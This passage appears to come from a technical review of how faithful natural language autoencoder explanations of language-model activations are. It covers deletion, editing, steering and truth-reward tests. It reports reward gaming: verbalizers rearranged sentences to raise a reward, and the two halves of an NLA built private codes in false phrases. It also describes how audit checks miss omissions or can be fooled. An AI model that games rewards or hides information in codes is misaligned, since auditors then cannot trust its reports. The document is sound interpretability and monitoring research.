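An explanation can fail by leaving something out or by containing something false. Reconstruction error and substitution tests both measure the quality of the rebuilt vector, so they test the explanation's text only indirectly, through the reconstructor's output. Researchers have also tested the text more directly by deleting or altering single claims, steering the model with an edited explanation, or checking whether the explanation helps predict the model's behaviour. Most of these tests are better at catching false statements than omissions.

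### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between the part of an explanation that identifies an activation and the part that characterizes it. In their example, the first part is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second would not change the score, and replacing it with a false claim (say, that the model is estimating the reader's social class) would change the score only as far as the new words alter the reconstructed vector.

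Retrieval tests have the same weakness, since a good summary of the passage would be enough to pass. Chalnev's explanations passed one such test 95.7% of the time, but according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Chalnev took this result as "mostly confirm[ing] that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". The same paper cites a finding by Anurin that much of the reconstruction quality of released NLAs comes from "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt".

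It also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows how little the score constrains the text. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the summaries used for the warm start. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for one NLA, and false statements related to the passage for the other. After the warm start, the NLA with the false summaries had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the ordinary one. By the end of reinforcement learning, the two had reached 0.68 and 0.70.

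A judge model then split 1,000 explanations from each NLA into claims and checked them against the passages. It rated 99.3% of the claims from the NLA with the false start as implausible. The ordinary NLA did better, but only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, down from the 21% measured after the warm start. These rates depend on the judge and on what counts as a claim, so they can't be compared directly with rates from other studies.

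Text written to be false can rebuild an activation well partly because some of it is true. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when told to write only false statements. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other paragraphs of the false text may also convey the general theme while getting the details wrong. The FVE therefore can't be used to detect omissions or false statements.

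The same experiments show how quickly the reward removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. In one run, Claude added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to copy it. Within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, the sentence was gone from every explanation. It was the same for all activations, so it gave no information about any particular one, and it took up space in a text of at most 150 tokens. A claim about a faint feature helps reconstruction a little, so the reward should also push against it, but less strongly.

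### Deleting a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations produced by the NLA for Opus 4.6. Removing true claims raised the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but only on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged each one. About 64% of the claims about themes were correct, compared with only 28% of those naming people or other entities and 24% of those citing details.

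A simple model shows what effect a deletion should have. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are right with probability $p$. A right claim means that the activation contains a feature of magnitude $a$, and a wrong one means that it does not. The reconstructor's best guess after reading the claim is a strength of $pa$. If it guesses zero without the claim, deleting the claim changes the squared error by

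$$+(2p-p^2)\,a^2\ \text{ if the claim is true},\qquad -p^2a^2\ \text{ if it is false}$$

Deleting a claim from an explanation can in principle show whether the claim is true, but the resulting change in reconstruction error shrinks with the square of the feature's magnitude. For a detail that is right 24% of the time and a feature with a 1% share of the activation, deleting a true claim raises the error by about 0.004, and deleting a false one lowers it by about 0.0006.

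Changes in wording can easily hide differences of this size. In experiments on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the original by 1.78 degrees on average. From the usual error of 22 degrees, this adds about 0.024 to the squared error, six times the effect of deleting the true claim. A few rewrites that badly damaged the reconstruction probably account for much of this average. Still, a deletion test would have trouble distinguishing a true claim about a faint feature from a false one.

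Repetition weakens the test further. If an explanation mentions the same thing in every paragraph, deleting one mention has little effect because the others still convey it.

In the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, deleting false claims related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated false ones. A false detail often conveys a true theme, which the simple model misses because it treats a false claim as uninformative about everything else. For example, one explanation mentioned a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage, which was about Korean historical records, never named. The wrong title still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the error tracks how close a claim is to the activation's content, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. They also note that a strong preference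 for truth should make false claims rarer during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat.

Deleting claims from an explanation only tests the claims already there, so it can't reveal omissions. The reverse test would add a candidate claim and check whether the reconstruction improves. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a control of this kind, appending candidates and ranking them by score. The control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A topic is usually a large feature, so the test would probably do worse on small ones.

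Another check is whether a claim recurs across tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring in several explanations were more likely to be true, so they put more weight on those claims when they read explanations. This is a sensible guard against false claims, but an auditor who follows it will tend to dismiss a faint feature that the verbalizer mentions only once.

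### Changing a single claim

Deleting a claim also shortens the text, so replacing it with a false alternative of the same length gives a cleaner comparison. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes single-claim edits of this kind. In an explanation that mentioned trademark compliance, for example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left everything else alone. The table compares several kinds of change, and its middle column shows how much further each one moved the rebuilt vector from the original activation.

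| Change to the explanation | Increase in angular error | How often the original explanation scored better |
|---|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° | 48–51% |
| One claim made false | 0.06° | 60% |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° | not reported |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86° | 100% |

A true explanation in different words thus lost about 30 times as much accuracy as a false one in nearly the same words. The altered explanations still identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

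The false claim adds little error because it shifts the rebuilt vector only slightly, and almost perpendicular to the existing error. The rebuilt vector was already 22 degrees away from the activation, and changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees. Perpendicular errors combine like the legs of a right triangle, so the new error is about $\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}$, or 22.06 degrees. This adds about 0.0008 to the squared error, roughly as much as completely losing a feature with a 0.08% share.

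As noted earlier, the 60% figure is barely distinguishable from chance, and all the altered claims concerned the input text.

Dingeto ran a larger test on a released NLA for the same model, altering 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The score was the cosine, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is a perfect match. The explanations averaged 0.84. Dingeto called a claim grounded if altering it lowered the score by more than a threshold. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

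Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test is insensitive, and small features are one reason for that insensitivity. Suppose an explanation perfectly conveys a feature with a 1% share, and altering its claim about that feature makes the reconstructor substitute a different feature of the same size. The cosine falls by about 0.01. If mismatched activations have a cosine of 0.7, the rescaled score falls by 0.033, which is below the middle threshold. The claim would count as ungrounded even though it is true and the reconstructor uses it correctly.

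Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation. Probes trained directly on the activations were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. A verbalizer that gets an absent fact wrong has invented it rather than neglected a feature. But Dingeto also reports that the model's own next-token predictions reflected details of this kind in late layers. So some details may matter to the output while barely affecting a reconstruction, as we would expect from small features with large effects.

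Altering all the specific claims at once has a larger effect than altering one. In an experiment with an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, replacing every name, number and quotation in 400 explanations with another of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22. Replacing the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of the specific claims in this NLA's explanations had no support in the input. The specifics thus matter to the reconstructor as a group, even when most are wrong and no single one matters much. A set of wrong names from the right field may be enough to indicate the field.

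### False wording that the reconstructor relies on

The two halves of an NLA train together, so they can come to use a false phrase as a code. Dingeto tested for this in small artificial tasks, generating each story or marketplace description from a template with slots whose contents were known. In all five runs of ordinary NLA training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. In one case, a slot's content appeared only after the token whose activation the NLA read. The activation could not have contained that content, but the two halves still used the sentence about the slot to pass on other information.

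Dingeto detected these codes by swapping in a second reconstructor that had never been trained on the pair's explanations. With the original reconstructor, altering the statements that carried codes lowered the score in 53% to 89% of cases. With the new one, it did so in only 8% to 23%, while true statements mattered about as much as before. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true statements should have lost their effect too.

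Codes are also relevant to omission, because a sentence that carries a code takes up space without describing what it appears to describe. In the marketplace task, probes could read some slots from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the explanations stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

The larger NLAs show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. In the experiments on the released Qwen NLA, a rewrite by a separate model typically moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so the reconstruction depends more on word order than on word choice.

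However, a paraphrase test detects only codes that depend on particular wording. It can't detect ordinary false statements. If an explanation names the wrong Korean king, a French translation names the same king, and the reconstructor can still infer the right dynasty. The test also can't detect omissions, because a faithful paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

### Editing an explanation and steering with the difference

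Another test asks whether a statement describes something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model usually completes the rhyme with "rabbit". At the line break before the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit many times. They rewrote it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They then ran the reconstructor on both versions, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two rebuilt vectors, and added it to the activation at the line break:

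$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

From $\alpha=0.5$ upwards, the model no longer wrote "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research located the planning.

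A second experiment used a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user request for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not name the output it produced. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

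The formula scales $\Delta$ to a fixed length, whatever the size of the original difference, so this is one of the few tests that are not biased against small features. For the same reason, a successful edit does not show that the feature mattered at its natural size. If $\Delta$ is at right angles to the activation, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 makes the edit account for 20% of the result's squared length. A mouse vector of that size might change the rhyme even if the original activation had contained no plan to write "rabbit". To rule this out, researchers could apply the same edit at tokens where the explanation doesn't mention such a plan, and compare the effects.

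Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the reward experiment shows the model believed even numbers would be rewarded. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On their reading, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

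They propose three conditions for accepting an explanation. Researchers should test a sample of its characterizing statements by intervening on the model. They should report identifying and characterizing statements separately, to show which ones the reconstruction score supports. And they should report the rate of false statements about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate among statements that nobody can check. The proposed requirements are stricter where a mistake would do more harm, so the last two conditions might be enough for exploratory work, but an audit would also need the intervention test.

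To run that test with little effort, they suggest editing one characterizing statement and checking whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it does, researchers can steer with the difference between the two rebuilt vectors; otherwise the statement stays unverified. If the change must exceed a threshold, the first step is too strict for small features, because editing a true statement may move the vector only slightly. Steering rescales the difference anyway, so it would be better to steer with every difference that is consistent across several rewordings.

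Steering can show that a statement in an explanation is probably false, if the change that the statement predicts doesn't appear. It can test for an omission only if someone already suspects what is missing and adds it to the explanation. Even then, a successful result would show that the reconstructor can produce a direction for the missing concept, not that the activation contained it.

### Changing the prompt and predicting the result

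Researchers can also change the model's input and check whether the explanations change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble ordinary use. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. After the rewriting, the explanations referred to being tested less often or equally often in all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise. In ordinary coding sessions with Claude, the explanations referred to being tested in 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

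This kind of test can detect omissions. If a change to the prompt should strongly affect what the model represents but the explanations stay the same, the explanations are probably missing something. The test is a weaker check on what a statement in an explanation means. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation encoding only how artificial a prompt is would respond to the same changes, so the results do not show that the model believes it is being tested.

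A more demanding test uses the explanation to predict what the model will do after a change to its prompt. An explanation that omits the reason for a decision, or gives a false one, should lead to worse predictions. In a 2026 paper by Karvonen et al., cited by Bazzani and Mossing, predictions made with NLAs were no better than those made from the transcript alone.

This does not show that the explanations omitted something. Suppose a model answers B to a prompt that has a mark next to B. The activation may record that B is marked and that the model favours B. But it need not record whether the model would have chosen B without the mark, because that is a fact about a different run. Even a perfect description of the activation might then not help answer that question.

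The transcript alone can also be a very strong baseline. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a method that reads both the transcript and the activations can beat one that reads only the transcript only on questions that the transcript does not settle. It cites research by Li and others showing that existing benchmarks for methods that verbalize activations can be solved from the transcript alone. So a good test of omission needs cases where two models read the same text but have different activations, for example because one has been steered. Any difference in the predictions must then come from the activations.

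### Rewarding true claims

The reconstruction reward barely penalizes false claims, so Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy during a short final training phase of 50 iterations. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims. Apart from the drop in sensitivity to injected concepts mentioned earlier, no test result got meaningfully worse. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training instead, the explanations became vague and hedged.

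Vagueness is a good strategy for a verbalizer that earns a reward for every true claim. Suppose that each true claim earns 1 point and each false one costs 1. If "the text is about history" is right 95% of the time, it earns 0.9 on average. If "the text is about a purge in sixteenth-century Korea" is right 40% of the time, it loses 0.2. The second claim would tell an auditor far more when it is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures this as the informativeness of a claim $c$:

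$$I(c)=-\log\mu(c)$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the fraction of activations for which the claim is true. With base-2 logarithms, a claim that is true of one activation in 20 has about 4 bits of information, and one that is true of one in a million has about 20. "The model is processing text" is always true, so it has 0 bits. Rewarding truth without considering informativeness reduces false statements but risks more omissions.

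Another proposal, from July 2026, replaces the judge model with a simple search. The reward includes the fraction of names, numbers and similar specifics in the explanation that also appear in the input. Over 800 further training steps on Qwen 3.6-27B, this fraction rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. Judge models preferred the new explanations in 84% of comparisons, compared with 55% for explanations produced by ordinary reinforcement learning.

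These results suggest that the false names were unnecessary for reconstruction, since true ones worked equally well. But the search counts only exact matches, so it penalizes anything the model has inferred. For example, when Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas as an intermediate step, which other researchers have confirmed by intervention. An explanation that names Texas would lose reward if the question never mentions it. Auditors want this kind of information, since anyone can read the input. A truth reward based on the input therefore improves statements about the text, but it may well lead the verbalizer to omit the model's own conclusions.

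Rewarding a verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction does not work well either. Dingeto tried two ways of training with such a reward. Both raised the reward, but a separate audit found no increase in grounded claims. Instead, the verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes adding a term that rewards the NLA for scoring a true explanation above altered versions of it. Nobody has yet tested this. The term might also address omission if the altered versions left out a true claim instead of falsifying one. But researchers would need to know which claims are true of the activation, and for statements about the model's own reasoning they usually don't.

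### Training the target model to be readable

The repairs so far change the NLA and leave the target model alone. Dingeto trains the target model itself, so that chosen information stays easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that predict the chosen information from one layer's activation. The model then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

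where the first term is the ordinary next-token loss, the second is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets its weight. This is a direct way to counter neglect of a feature that researchers care about, because the model has to represent the feature clearly whether or not it helps to predict the next word.

In the small artificial tasks, new probes could then recover all of the chosen information, and the next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Explanations from new NLAs trained on these models almost always gave the chosen information correctly, and the private codes did not appear.

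The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Here the chosen information was whether certain words had recently appeared in the text. With 64 such words, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a noticeable loss of quality. Of the words that a new NLA mentioned, 44% were present, compared with 6% for a model trained without RECAP. The explanations mentioned 29% of the chosen words that were present, compared with 7% without RECAP.

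That still leaves out 71% of them, although the information was easy to read. When a probe reported the same share of the words as the verbalizer, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizer. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap. So the verbalizer can leave out a feature that is clearly present in the activation.

Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the verbalizer. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time on the RECAP model and 82.3% of the time on the ordinary model. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who swapped a true word in the explanation for a false one, choosing the swap that gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim. The RECAP probe still ranked the true claims higher 95.2% of the time, while the ordinary model's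 probe did no better than chance.

RECAP has to be part of training, and when training continued without its classifiers, the information became harder to read within a few hundred steps. The probe did better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one only for the chosen words. Making information readable also does not mean that the model uses it, since altering the chosen information in the activations barely changed the model's behaviour.

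The classifiers also need correct answers to learn from. Researchers can get these from the passage when the classifiers are tested on its words. For a suspicion that the model never writes down, they would have to create the suspicion deliberately or find another way to know when the model has it.
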